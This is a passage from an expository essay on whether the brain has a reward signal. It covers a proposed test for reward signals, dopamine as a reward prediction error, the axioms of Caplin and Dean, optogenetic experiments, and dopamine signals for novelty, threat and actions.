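This works only if the variable that looks like a chance of winning really represents one, and recording a neuron does not by itself show what it represents. According to *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025), recordings can distinguish two models that predict the same choices only if the models imply different distributions, given those choices, for the quantities that the recorded activity encodes. Recordings of δ therefore could not distinguish the two versions of the tone and food example. Recordings of a candidate for r could, because the candidate should be active during eating in one version and just before eating in the other.

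### Inside the animal but outside the agent

Diagrams of reinforcement learning usually show reward as an arrow from the environment to the agent, but the environment can include parts of an animal's own body. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. This rule places a robot's motors and sensors in the environment, along with an animal's muscles and sense organs. The reward computation belongs there too, even though it presumably takes place inside the animal's body, because it defines the agent's task and so the agent must not be able to alter it at will.

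Barto's 2012 chapter applies this to the brain. The agent is only the component of an animal that handles reward-based learning, and the "critic" that computes the reward is in the animal's nervous system. The agent's actions may include releasing a hormone as well as making movements. When we call the newcomer the agent, we are using shorthand for part of the newcomer's brain, and the rest of that brain belongs to the environment, along with the two bakeries.

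Treating the agent as one part of the brain removes one source of confusion between Turner and Collman. Collman saw no reason to single out one part of a person's mental life as the reward. But another part of the brain can then train the agent, the way a programmer's code trains a program. Byrnes proposes dividing the brain this way, into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem.

Collman could answer that anyone can draw such a border anywhere. Sutton and Barto partly agree, writing that the border depends on which states, actions and rewards one chooses to study. They add that a complicated robot may contain several agents, with the decisions of some forming part of the situation others face. The choice is still limited, because the learning on one side of the border must not be able to set the number that comes from the other side. Experiments must establish whether a particular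 brain signal meets this condition.

### A working test for reward signals

For a program, the slot definition is enough, because one can read the algorithm. For a brain, nobody has the algorithm, so a researcher needs evidence that a signal fills the slot. The following working test brings together what the previous arguments require. It is not an established definition in neuroscience. Activity in the brain counts as a reward signal if:

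1. it depends on what happened;
2. the learning that it drives does not set it;
3. its sign fixes the direction in which it changes behaviour;
4. researchers can substitute it or block it with the expected effect.

The first condition excludes signals that are only part of the choice. If some neurons fired whenever the newcomer turned towards the square, whatever the rolls were like, their activity would track the newcomer's choices but not whether those choices turned out well. The condition also excludes in-the-moment reward. "What happened" includes events in the body, such as the newcomer's stomach filling up.

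Without the second condition, values and prediction errors would count as rewards. In the example, the error at the food was 1 on the first trial and 0.5 on the second, while the reward stayed at 1. A researcher can test for this difference in an animal by giving it the same food in the same bodily state before and after training. If a brain signal's response to the food shrinks as the animal learns to predict the food, it is not a reward signal, although it may well be a teaching signal. The condition also prevents learning from setting the reward directly, which could raise the reward without making anything better for the animal.

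A reward signal may still depend on something learned elsewhere. For example, part of the brain might learn from visual experience to recognise faces, and an innate circuit might produce a reward when it detects a friendly face. The reward would then depend on this visual learning, but not on the learning that the reward drives.

The third condition separates evaluation from other kinds of feedback. Barto contrasts a critic, which only scores an action, with a teacher, which tells the learner what it should have done. Suppose someone reaches for a cup and misses it by two centimetres to the left. A signal that shifts the next reach to the right is a teaching signal. It could have a plus or minus sign for left and right, but the sign wouldn't indicate whether the reach was good or bad. With a reward signal, one sign makes whatever the animal did before it more likely, and the opposite sign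 makes it less likely. Which sign we call positive is a convention, so an account that reverses both the reward and the learning rule describes the same signal and doesn't count as a rival.

A reward signal has to change behaviour through learning, because some other signals affect behaviour directly. Barto describes a 1971 experiment by Mollenauer in which rats learned to run along an alley for food. Hungry rats ran faster than well-fed ones. Rats that had trained while hungry slowed down immediately when tested well fed, before they could have learned that the food was now less rewarding. A hunger signal could therefore alter behaviour without having trained it.

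The fourth condition is necessary because activity that only accompanies a reward can satisfy the others. When an animal eats, many signals in its brain change together, and most of them may have nothing to do with learning. A researcher has to produce the candidate signal without food to see whether the animal learns, and block the signal during eating to see whether learning stops.

Experiments like this can even distinguish the two versions of the tone and the food. Suppose a researcher silences the input that carries r while the animal eats on the first trial. If the reward is at the food, the error falls from 1 to 0, and the animal learns nothing from the meal. If the reward is at the tone, the input carries nothing during eating, so the error is still 1. Now suppose the researcher instead silences the input just before eating, as the tone gives way to food. If the reward is at the food,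 this makes no difference. If it is at the tone, the error becomes 0 + (−1) − 0 = −1, the value of the tone falls to −0.5, and the animal should begin to avoid the tone.

The researcher must interfere with r and not δ, since both versions make the same predictions about δ. The researcher can tell which of the two an electrode has reached. If r is forced to be 1 in the food situation on every trial, the value of the situation approaches 1 and learning stops, because the animal comes to predict the artificial reward. If δ is forced to be 1, the value rises by 0.5 on every trial, without limit in the simple algorithm. In a real brain something would eventually limit the increase, but the value should still go well beyond the level that an artificial reward could reach.

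The test doesn't settle every case. Activity in the taste nerves depends on what the newcomer ate, and learning probably changes it little. Stimulating these nerves might well teach someone to repeat an action. But if the taste of a sweet roll attracts a hungry person and puts off someone who has eaten five, the activity has no fixed effect on behaviour and fails the third condition. A signal deeper in the brain that already reflects hunger would be a better candidate. When a signal's effect depends only slightly on other things, it is harder to say whether we should call it a reward signal or one of the inputs from which the brain computes reward.

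Several signals in the same brain could pass the test, as both scores would in the robot with a battery and a collision detector. A signal can also pass even if the animal doesn't maximise it or know about it.

### Whether "reinforcement learning" is the right name

Some researchers would rather not describe the brain in these terms at all. Byrnes has argued about this with the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh, and later summarised the disagreement from his notes, warning that Sennesh might not endorse the summary. Sennesh discusses allostasis, the regulation of the body in anticipation of its needs, in the Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Conversation with Benjamin Lyons, Eli Sennesh, and Jordan Theriault*.

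According to Byrnes, Sennesh dislikes the term "reinforcement learning" for two reasons. It implies that reward is something in the environment, when an internal function computes it from signals inside the brain. It also implies that the brain maximises a sum of future rewards with exponential discounting. Byrnes prefers to keep the term. He thinks if someone published the brain's algorithms as computer code, everyone in AI would call them reinforcement learning and use them on reinforcement learning problems. He also points out that psychologists used the word "reinforcement" in this sense long before computer scientists did.

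Sutton and Barto draw the border between agent and environment so that a reward can be in the agent's environment and still be in the brain, which resolves the complaint about the environment. The complaint about maximisation, which Collman also makes, is more serious. Byrnes notes that most reinforcement learning algorithms eventually learn behaviour that maximises the discounted sum of rewards if they have unlimited time in a finite environment and explore it completely. There is no general guarantee outside those conditions. The sum therefore describes what the learning rule would achieve under ideal conditions that no human life comes close to meeting.

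Byrnes admits that whether the brain does reinforcement learning depends largely on how broadly one defines the term. The brain does not do it if the term covers only the algorithms that AI researchers currently publish under that name. But if the term covers anything like the law of effect, even animals without brains do it. Horridge found learning of this kind in headless cockroaches and locusts. In a typical experiment, researchers wired together two legs from different animals. Whenever one leg extended far enough to touch salt water, both received a shock, so the other leg got shocks unrelated to its position. When the researchers later tested the legs separately, the leg that had controlled the shocks bent far enough to avoid them significantly more often than the other leg. Explaining this result does not require values or discounting, so meeting the broad definition does not show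 that a brain contains anything like the temporal-difference rule.

Byrnes also thinks that reinforcement learning describes only some of what the brain does, which fits Barto's point that the agent is one component of an animal. In *Re SMTM*, he compares grand theories of the brain to a theory of the body that tries to explain the shoulder's ball-and-socket joint and the kidney's filtering of blood in the same way.

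Byrnes suggested replacing the phrase "the brain's model-based RL system" with "the brain's Bellman-solving system" when talking to Sennesh. The new name refers to the Bellman equation, in which the value of a situation equals the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. Predicted values satisfy this equation exactly when the prediction error, δ, is zero on average. Under either name, the claim is that part of the brain keeps adjusting its predictions until they satisfy the equation, and researchers can test this by recording from neurons while an animal learns.

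## Dopamine as a reward prediction error

The best-known candidate for a reward signal in the brain is the activity of the midbrain's dopamine neurons. Recordings from monkeys in the early 1990s showed that this activity behaves much more like δ, the prediction error, than like r, the reward term. Earlier experiments had led many neuroscientists to think that dopamine put all experiences on a common scale of reward, and that animals chose whatever would bring them the most of it.

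### The recordings from monkeys

Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded the firing of dopamine neurons in thirsty monkeys. *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics* (Caplin and Dean, 2008) describes an experiment in which a monkey heard a tone and got fruit juice shortly afterwards. At first the neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived and did not respond to the tone. Once the monkey had learned that the tone predicted juice, the neurons responded to the tone and no longer to the juice. If the tone sounded but no juice followed, their firing fell below its background level when the juice was due.

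This example adds one step, the arrival of the tone, to the earlier example of the tone and the food. The monkey cannot predict when the next tone will come, so the value just before it stays close to 0. After training, the tone has a value of about 1, so its arrival produces a large δ.

| Event | Reward r | Prediction error δ | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice before training | 1 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Burst |
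| Tone after training | 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | Burst |
| Expected juice | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | No response |
| Expected juice withheld | 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Pause |

The neurons' firing matches δ in all four rows but r only in the first. Neurons that signalled r would respond to the juice every time. Value does not fit the recordings either, because the monkey expects juice from the start of the tone until the juice arrives, but the neurons fire only briefly when the tone begins.

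Dopamine activity is still often called a reward signal, even though it has been found to encode a prediction error. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) uses both descriptions in one sentence, classing the signal as a prediction error and saying that dopamine neurons send "a global reward signal" to the striatum and frontal cortex. This is harmless among people who know what Schultz means. But the signal does not respond to an expected drink, so it cannot tell us what the brain innately scores as good.

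The match with δ is also looser than the table suggests. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* reports recordings from 44 dopamine neurons in rats. Only 13 changed their firing significantly after an unexpected reward, and only 7 when an expected reward was omitted, though average firing changed in the direction δ predicts in both cases.

Dopamine neurons also fire slowly at rest, so their firing rate can rise much further than it can fall. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, worked out how this affects recordings averaged over many trials when rewards come only some of the time. Prediction errors then never disappear, and because the dips in firing are smaller than the bursts, the two don't cancel out. The average should therefore climb steadily in the run-up to the reward. Other researchers had seen this climb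 and taken it for a separate signal of uncertainty.

### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Some researchers reject the prediction error account. One rival view is that dopamine responds to salience, roughly how surprising or attention-grabbing an event is. Another is that it guides attention and has nothing to do with reward. Caplin and Dean thought the usual experiments could not settle the matter, because nobody can observe rewards or expectations directly.

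To get around this, researchers usually assume that reward is proportional to the amount of something good, such as millilitres of juice or dollars. They also assume a particular learning rule, use it to calculate δ for every trial, and check whether brain activity rises and falls with δ. If it doesn't, the prediction error account may be wrong, or the researchers may have chosen the wrong learning rule. Even when activity does follow δ, a supporter of the salience account can redefine salience until it fits the data equally well.

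A high correlation between brain activity and prediction errors may also be weak evidence that the activity signals those errors. Caplin and Dean simulated a published experiment and found that the reward on each trial and the prediction errors from two different learning rules followed almost the same line when plotted. In that experiment, a brain area that only tracked the available money would have looked like one that signals prediction errors.

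Caplin and Dean wanted to know what dopamine responses would contradict the prediction error account, whatever anyone assumed about rewards and expectations. They took their solution from economics. Economists had long said that people maximise "utility", which nobody can observe, and in 1938 Paul Samuelson asked what this implied about people's choices. It implies that the choices must be consistent. In the simplest case, someone who chooses x over y must not choose y over x on another occasion. Caplin and Dean write that without such a rule, Samuelson would have called the concept of utility vacuous, as Collman called in-the-moment reward.

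### The three axioms

In their setting, someone faces a lottery and then learns which prize it has produced. A lottery is any known set of chances, including certainty. Let A(z, p) be the activity of a brain signal when prize z comes from lottery p. The signal counts as a reward prediction error if one can assign a number to every prize and every lottery so that:

- activity is higher when the prize has a higher number;
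- activity is lower when the lottery has a higher number;
- activity is the same whenever the prize and the lottery have equal numbers, as they do when the prize was certain.

The numbers represent reward and expected reward, and any numbers that work are acceptable. Caplin and Dean showed that a signal of this kind must satisfy three axioms.

**Consistent prize ordering.** If one prize produces more activity than another when both could have come from the same lottery, it does so for every lottery that can produce both:

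if A(z, p) > A(w, p), then A(z, q) > A(w, q).

**Consistent lottery ordering.** If a prize produces more activity when it comes from one lottery than from another, so does every other prize that both lotteries can produce:

if A(z, p) > A(z, q), then A(w, p) > A(w, q).

**No surprise equivalence.** All prizes produce the same activity when the person was certain to get them:

A(z, certain z) = A(w, certain w).

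When there are only two prizes, any signal that obeys these axioms fits the definition. With more prizes, some further technical conditions are necessary.

To see how the axioms work, suppose the bakery on the square starts selling rolls in sealed bags. Each bag holds either a good roll or a dry one, and the chance of a good roll is three in four for a red bag and one in four for a blue bag. The newcomer can also buy a labelled bag and know what is inside. As before, we score a good roll 8 and a dry roll 2, so a red bag is worth 6.5 on average and a blue bag 3.5.

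The table gives invented firing rates, in spikes per second, for three brain cells when the newcomer opens the bag. The error cell's rate is 5 plus the roll's score minus the bag's average. The reward cell's rate is the roll's score. The surprise cell's rate is 8 times the chance that the bag would have held the other roll.

| Roll and bag | Error cell | Reward cell | Surprise cell |
|---|---|---|---|
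| Good roll, red bag | 6.5 | 8 | 2 |
| Dry roll, red bag | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Good roll, blue bag | 9.5 | 8 | 6 |
| Dry roll, blue bag | 3.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Good roll, labelled bag | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Dry roll, labelled bag | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The error cell satisfies all three axioms. The good roll produces more activity than the dry one, both from a red bag (6.5 against 0.5) and from a blue bag (9.5 against 3.5). Blue bags produce more activity than red bags, both for the good roll (9.5 against 6.5) and for the dry roll (3.5 against 0.5). The labelled bags both produce an activity of 5.

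The reward cell fails the third axiom because it fires at 8 for a guaranteed good roll and at 2 for a guaranteed dry one. The surprise cell satisfies the third axiom but fails the first two, because the dry roll produces more activity than the good roll when they come from a red bag and less when they come from a blue one. No choice of rewards or expectations could make either cell fit the prediction error account.

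The third axiom matters more than it seems to, because a cell can obey the first two without signalling anything like a prediction error. A cell that added the roll's score to the bag's average would do so. It would fire at 14.5 for a good roll from a red bag and 11.5 for one from a blue bag, and at 8.5 and 5.5 for the dry rolls. It would break the third axiom only with the labelled bags, where it would fire at 16 for a good roll and 4 for a dry one instead of equally for both.

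### Tests in people and rats

Dean's *Neuroeconomics Lecture 1* describes a test of the axioms in people using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through blood oxygen levels. Fourteen people took part, but the experimenters dropped two for moving too much. Each lottery offered a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance of winning $5, with a loss of $5 otherwise. Each person started with $100 and completed 256 trials in the scanner. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that receives many dopamine fibres, satisfied all three axioms.

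*Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model* (Rutledge, Dean and colleagues, 2010) compared activity in several brain regions while people received uncertain rewards. Activity in the striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and the posterior cingulate cortex satisfied the axioms. Activity in the anterior insula, a part of the cortex folded beneath the side of the brain, did not. Insula activity looked more like a response to salience, as the surprise cell's does. This failure shows that the test can distinguish signals that researchers might otherwise confuse.

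fMRI measures blood oxygen rather than dopamine, and blood oxygen changes too slowly to separate signals that follow each other closely. Dean suggests that the activity in the accumbens may have combined two signals with different delays and strengths, and that their sum could obey the axioms even if neither signal did. *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error* (Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues, 2012) applied the same criteria to magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of brain activity within milliseconds but cannot identify dopamine either.

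In *Neural Representation of Economic Parameters by Dopamine Release* (2012), Hart measured dopamine itself. He placed carbon-fibre electrodes in the nucleus accumbens of rats and recorded the small current that dopamine produces when it oxidises. He published this work with Rutledge and others in 2014. The rats could press two levers. At first, the rich lever gave four food pellets 75% of the time and one pellet otherwise, while the poor lever gave four pellets 25% of the time and one otherwise. Later, the rich lever always gave four pellets and the poor lever always gave one. Four rats completed the experiment, with six working electrodes between them.

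Four pellets produced more dopamine than one in all 12 comparisons (six electrodes and two levers), as the first axiom requires. The same prize produced more dopamine after the poor lever than after the rich one in 10 of 12 comparisons, which is consistent with the second axiom. When the rats knew what was coming, four pellets produced more dopamine than one at four electrodes and less at two, and the average difference was not significant. This is consistent with the third axiom, but a study with only six electrodes could easily have missed a modest difference.

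The result also depends on timing. Hart averaged the dopamine level over a 1.1-second window centred two seconds after the reward began. He chose this window based on the rats' responses to unexpected pellets. When he later tried 118 windows, only those centred 2.0 or 2.1 seconds after the reward clearly supported both of the first two axioms, and some earlier and later windows violated the third. Dopamine release therefore contains a prediction error about two seconds after the reward begins, but may well carry something else at other times.

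In this task, dopamine fell about as much for a bad surprise as it rose for an equally large good one. Dopamine lingers between cells, so its level may reflect how long the neurons pause as well as how fast they fire. This could make up for their low background firing rate. But in a second experiment, where a cue sometimes brought food and sometimes nothing, Hart found that dopamine rose strongly with good surprises and hardly changed with the size of bad ones.

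Researchers have also used the axioms to reject a popular measure, the body's responses during fear conditioning, which psychologists have sometimes read as prediction errors. In *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning*, Liu, Linnell and Bach (2026) studied people who learned that certain cues could precede a painful electric shock. They combined data from eight earlier studies with 264 participants, in which one cue was followed by a shock half the time and another never was. They also ran a new experiment with 29 people, in which three cues were followed by a shock 20, 50 or 80% of the time.

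Skin conductance, pupil size and depth of breathing all increased more after a shock than after no shock. If these responses were prediction errors, a shock would count as a larger outcome than no shock, and the risky cue would predict a larger outcome than the safe one. The absence of a shock should then produce a smaller response after the risky cue than after the safe cue. In the combined studies, skin conductance and breathing instead showed a larger response after the risky cue when no shock came. Pupil size and heart rate changed in more complicated ways over time, but Liu and colleagues found no support for a prediction error in them either.

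After a cue that led to a shock half the time, people responded more to the shock than to its absence. Both outcomes were equally surprising, so surprise alone did not explain the responses. In the new experiment, the probability of a shock had no consistent effect on the responses. None of the experiments included a cue that always led to a shock, so they could not test the third axiom. Liu and colleagues also point out that the brain may compute prediction errors that never affect sweating or breathing.

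### An ordering, but of what?

The axioms are the closest thing in this literature to the "crisp and clear mechanistic notion" that Collman asked for, but they define a prediction error rather than a reward. The axioms treat reward only as whatever ordering of prizes makes the signal's activity consistent, and they don't require that ordering to run from worse to better.

A fourth cell could fire at 10 minus the rate of the error cell. It would fire at 3.5 for a good roll and 9.5 for a dry roll from a red bag, at 0.5 and 6.5 for the same rolls from a blue bag, and at 5 for each labelled bag. This cell also satisfies the axioms, with the dry roll ranked above the good one. So would a cell that signals errors in predicting weight, if one kind of roll is always heavier. Hart notes that the axioms allow four pellets to rank either above or below one, as long as the order stays the same. The worry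 that a cell may pass while tracking something other than value is realistic, since *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine in rats also tracks errors in predicting cues that have no value.

The axioms also do not determine how much better one prize is than another. Caplin and Dean point out in *The Neuroeconomic Theory of Learning* that any numbers that preserve the order fit the same data. If a good roll produces a burst twice as large as a mediocre roll does, the good roll was not necessarily twice as far above expectation. To conclude that it was, a researcher must also assume that activity depends only on the difference between the reward received and the reward predicted, and that equal steps in activity correspond to equal steps in that difference.

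The axioms also cannot separate primary reward from learned value. A $5 win can serve as a prize in the test just as juice can, even though people are not born wanting dollars. A tone that predicts juice could also be a prize, and the number the test assigns to it would reflect only learned value.

Evidence from outside the signal, such as the animal's choices, can fill the first of these gaps. In Hart's experiment, the rats' choices matched the ordering that dopamine implied. They chose the rich lever on 72% of free trials when the outcome was uncertain and on 85% when it was certain. Hart could have predicted the rats' preference from dopamine alone, and their choices could have contradicted that prediction.

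### Producing the signal artificially

The recordings alone cannot show that dopamine causes learning, so researchers have also interfered with it.

James Olds and Peter Milner reported the first experiment of this kind in 1954, although they were not looking for a prediction error. They put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats press a lever to turn on a brief electric current. Rats with the electrode in certain places, above all the septal area near the front of the brain, pressed the lever repeatedly without getting any food or water. The current was a reinforcer in Skinner's sense and, as Meehl required, could also strengthen other behaviour, such as running through a maze.

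The review *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* treats electrical self-stimulation as early evidence that dopamine neurons are involved in reward. On its own, this evidence is indirect because the current excites every kind of cell near the electrode, as well as passing fibres. It also cannot show whether the current replaced the reward (r), the prediction error (δ) or something else that makes an animal repeat an action.

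Optogenetics removed the first difficulty by letting researchers control one type of neuron without directly affecting its neighbours. They make the neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, then switch them on or off with light from an optical fibre. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg, Patricia Janak and colleagues used this method on rats' dopamine neurons in an experiment based on an effect called blocking.

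Blocking shows that pairing a cue with a reward is not enough for learning. Suppose a rat has learned that one cue predicts sugar water, and the experimenter then presents this cue together with a new one, followed by the same sugar water. The rat learns little about the new cue because the old one already predicts the sugar water. In the algorithm, the prediction error is δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so no value changes.

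Steinberg and her colleagues activated the dopamine neurons when the rats got the expected sugar water. If dopamine acts as δ, this should produce the missing error and the rats should learn about the new cue. When the new cue later appeared alone, these rats did spend more time looking for sugar water than rats that had received the same stimulation at other times. In other tests, the researchers stopped giving the sugar water, or replaced it with plain water, and activated the dopamine neurons when the sugar water was due. The rats went on responding to the cue for longer than rats without the stimulation, as if they were less disappointed.

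The light could instead have acted as extra reward in these experiments, since an artificial increase in r would also make the error positive and cause learning about the new cue. The monkey recordings make this unlikely, because natural bursts fade as the animal learns to predict the juice, and r does not fade.

In 2016, Chun Yun Chang, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and colleagues briefly silenced rats' dopamine neurons when a reward arrived, and the rats learned as if the reward had been worse than expected. This is hard to explain if dopamine only draws attention to things, because a change in attention should not reverse what an animal learns.

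In 2020, Etienne Maes, Schoenbaum and colleagues tested whether the dopamine burst at a cue that already predicts food is an error or the prediction itself. They silenced the dopamine neurons of rats at the start of the cue. If the burst were the prediction, silencing it should have made the food unexpected again and abolished blocking, but blocking survived. Silencing the burst did stop the rats from learning about a new cue that preceded the original one. In temporal-difference learning, this learning depends on the positive error produced when the original cue arrives.

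### Dopamine and the four conditions

Dopamine meets the first condition for a reward signal because it depends on what happened: after the same tone, delivering juice and withholding it have opposite effects on dopamine. It largely meets the third, since extra dopamine activity strengthens what the animal has learned and a pause weakens it. The negative side is less certain, because dopamine responds only weakly to bad surprises in some tasks. The optogenetic experiments show that dopamine meets the fourth condition.

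Dopamine fails the second test because the learning it drives changes its later response to the same juice. It is therefore a teaching signal that depends on reward rather than a reward signal.

One could object that the difference between the prediction error δ and the reward r hardly matters. The formula for δ, r + γV(s′) − V(s), has the same form as the rewards with added hints that Ng and his colleagues studied, with the value V in place of Φ. If the values stopped changing, an agent that took δ as its reward would have the same best behaviour as one that took r. This may be why people can call dopamine "the reward" and still make sensible predictions about a well-trained animal.

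But dopamine changes the values as the animal learns. If an animal wrongly expects something much better than an ordinary drink, getting the drink produces a negative prediction error. An account of the brain's reward function should not have to change every time the animal learns something.

When the juice surprises a monkey that has no expectations yet, both values are 0 and δ equals r, so the size of the first dopamine burst depends on the reward alone. The neurons can respond this way only if they receive information about the juice from elsewhere, along with the learned predictions that later cancel it. If the brain has an r, it is therefore among the inputs from which dopamine neurons obtain their error.

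## One teaching signal or several

The brain has teaching signals that do not depend on dopamine, and dopamine neurons themselves signal several things, some of which have little to do with reward. Many neuroscientists long assumed instead that dopamine neurons broadcast one message, the reward prediction error, to the striatum and much of the cortex. If they did, there might also be a single reward term behind that message, and we could reasonably call it "the reward".

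One of the best understood of the other teaching signals is in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. *Brain-AI convergence* (Ohmae and Ohmae, 2026) describes how a group of cells compares the cerebellum's predictions with the sensory input that follows. The resulting error signal weakens the connections that were active just before it. It occurs whenever a prediction is wrong, whether or not the surprise is good for the animal.

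Recordings from single dopamine neurons also show a mixture of signals. In *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) recorded 52 of them in mice that had learned to expect a reward two seconds after a tone began. The firing of 16 neurons tracked the reward, 9 the tone, 17 licking and 8 other movements. Thirteen tracked more than one of these, and 20 tracked none. Some of those 20 may have been ordinary prediction-error neurons, which should not respond to a reward that the mouse fully expects. The part of the striatum that a neuron probably projected to helped predict what it signalled, but the neuron's position in the midbrain did not.

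### Novelty and threat

The most unusual dopamine signals are in the tail, or rear end, of the striatum. In *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017) used optical fibres to record the activity of dopamine axons there in 12 mice, and in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, in 13. In the tail, a new odour produced a strong response that had weakened after five presentations. The ventral striatum showed no detectable response to a new odour, and began to respond only as the mouse learned that the odour led to water.

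The tail of the striatum responded to new odours, but the ventral striatum, where the reward prediction error is clearest, did not. This counts against some theorists' explanation that dopamine responds to new things because an animal might value them highly until they disappoint, which would predict a response in the ventral striatum too. The tail also responded to pleasant, unpleasant and neutral events, so its activity did not indicate whether an event was good.

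In 2018 the same laboratory reported that dopamine activity in the tail of the striatum rose with the intensity of a stimulus but did not track reward value. After the researchers destroyed the dopamine neurons that project there, mice still retreated from a new object at first but were less likely to keep avoiding it. Mice also learned to avoid a choice that activated dopamine axons in the tail of the striatum. Extra dopamine there seems to strengthen avoidance, whereas in the blocking experiments it strengthened the search for sugar water. We therefore need to know where a burst of dopamine is released to tell what an animal will learn from it.

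### Errors about the animal's own actions

An action prediction error is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly its brain predicted that action. Suppose the newcomer's brain predicts a turn towards the square with a probability of 0.5. When the newcomer turns that way, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the prediction then moves halfway towards what happened, it rises to 0.75, and the error for the same turn next time is 0.25. The quality of the roll does not affect the error. A learner with only this teaching signal would tend to repeat whatever it had done before, including buying dry rolls by the station.

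*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports a signal like this in the tail of the striatum. Mice heard a burst of tones and had to go left or right for water, depending on whether most of the tones were low or high. The researchers measured dopamine in the tail in 10 mice and in the ventral striatum in 7. In the tail, dopamine rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere. This response shrank as the mice learned the task and grew again when white noise replaced the familiar sound, although the movement was the same. Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected made no significant difference to dopamine in the tail.

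Greenstreet and colleagues then stimulated dopamine release in the tail while the mice were choosing. Over a session, they came to favour the side opposite the stimulated hemisphere. Stimulation at the time of the outcome had no such effect, and the mice neither sought nor avoided a place where they received it. This is good evidence that the signal strengthens the link between a sound and an action without making anything seem better or worse.

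The researchers excluded eight mice from the recordings because dopamine at the recording site responded to reward, which other laboratories had not seen in the tail. The fibres aimed at the tail may have missed in these mice, since the striatum just in front of it does respond to reward. But excluding them makes the absence of a reward response in the remaining mice less informative. The effects of white noise and stimulation are stronger evidence.

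In a computer model of the task, the program learned nothing useful from action errors alone, because it began by choosing at random and kept doing so. It could learn the task from reward errors alone, but it learned faster with both. Once reward errors had made the correct action more common, action errors made it a habit. Consistent with the model, nine mice without dopamine neurons projecting to the tail learned more slowly than five controls and reached a lower peak.

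The action error fails the first condition for a reward signal because it depends on what the animal did, not on the outcome. It also shows that a signal can strengthen behaviour without evaluating it, so finding a signal that trains behaviour is not enough to show that the brain has a reward signal.

Greenstreet and colleagues saw responses to threat in the same mice and the same region. But stimulating dopamine there did not make the mice avoid anything, even at higher power than was needed to change their choices. This conflicts with the 2018 result. They suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the threat and action signals. If so, the two experiments may have stimulated these groups to different degrees.

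### Links between events that have no value

Dopamine can also help an animal learn that one neutral event follows another. In 2017 Melissa Sharpe, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and colleagues tested this with a version of blocking that initially involved no food. Rats first learned that cue A came before cue X. The researchers then presented A with a new cue, C, again followed by X. Blocking would normally keep rats from learning much about C. In some rats, the researchers briefly activated dopamine neurons when X began.

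The researchers paired X with food only afterwards. When they later presented C alone, the rats that had received the stimulation with X looked for food more than they otherwise would have, although food had never followed C. The rats had evidently learned that C leads to X and combined this with what they later learned, that X leads to food. In another experiment, silencing dopamine neurons during the transition between two neutral cues prevented rats from learning the link between them.

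In 2020 Sharpe and colleagues reported three further experiments in which cues that came before such stimulation did not acquire value of their own. The rats instead linked the cues to whatever came next, which counts against the objection that the stimulation simply made C valuable. Costa and colleagues recorded errors about both neutral cues and reward in the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum, so learning about neutral events is not confined to the tail.

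This weakens the case that dopamine meets the third condition, that a signal's sign determines the direction in which it changes behaviour. The link from C to X made the rats look for food because X later led to food. If X had later led to a shock, the same link would presumably have made them afraid of C. Dopamine helped to form the link before anything had determined whether the rats would approach or retreat.

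### One reward, many errors

Other researchers keep the idea of a reward prediction error but suggest that it is divided among neurons. In 2024 Rachel Lee, Ilana Witten, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed that each dopamine neuron carries the error for one feature of the animal's situation. Neurons could then respond very differently to sights, positions and movements while all contributing to the same calculation.

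For example, suppose the newcomer stands outside the bakery and predicts the quality of the roll from the smell of bread, which adds 5 to the prediction, and the queue outside, which adds 1. The roll turns out to be an 8, so the total error is 8 − 6 = 2. If two neurons each get half the reward and subtract only their own feature's prediction, the error is 4 − 5 = −1 for the smell neuron and 4 − 1 = 3 for the queue neuron.

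| | Smell neuron | Queue neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward received | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Prediction | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Error | −1 | 3 | 2 |

A researcher who recorded only the smell neuron would conclude that the roll was worse than expected. But the two errors add up to the ordinary prediction error, so a region that received both signals could learn from their sum just as it would from a single error.

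In 2025 Margarida Sousa, Joseph Paton and colleagues proposed a different division, in which dopamine neurons differ in how steeply they discount delayed rewards and in which reward sizes they respond to most. With a discount factor of 0.9, a roll worth 8 that is two steps away and one worth 7.2 that is one step away are both worth 6.48 now, so the response of a single neuron with this factor could not distinguish them. With a factor of 0.5, the first roll is worth 2 and the second 3.6, so adding a neuron with this factor preserves information about timing that the first neuron alone loses. Sousa and colleagues found this kind of diversity in mice, and could reconstruct a map of how much reward was coming, and when, from 450 milliseconds of the neurons' response to a cue.

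Avvisati and colleagues suggest that neurons also differ in how optimistic their predictions are. In their model, a neuron that learns more from bad surprises than from good ones settles on a low estimate of the reward, so it keeps responding to the reward even after many repetitions. This could explain why dopamine axons in the outer parts of the striatum responded to a fully expected reward, while axons in the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum hardly did.

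In all three proposals, one reward could produce many different dopamine signals. Conversely, a brain could add up several rewards before computing a single error. We therefore cannot infer how many rewards the brain has from the number of dopamine signals.

### Learning backwards from the reward

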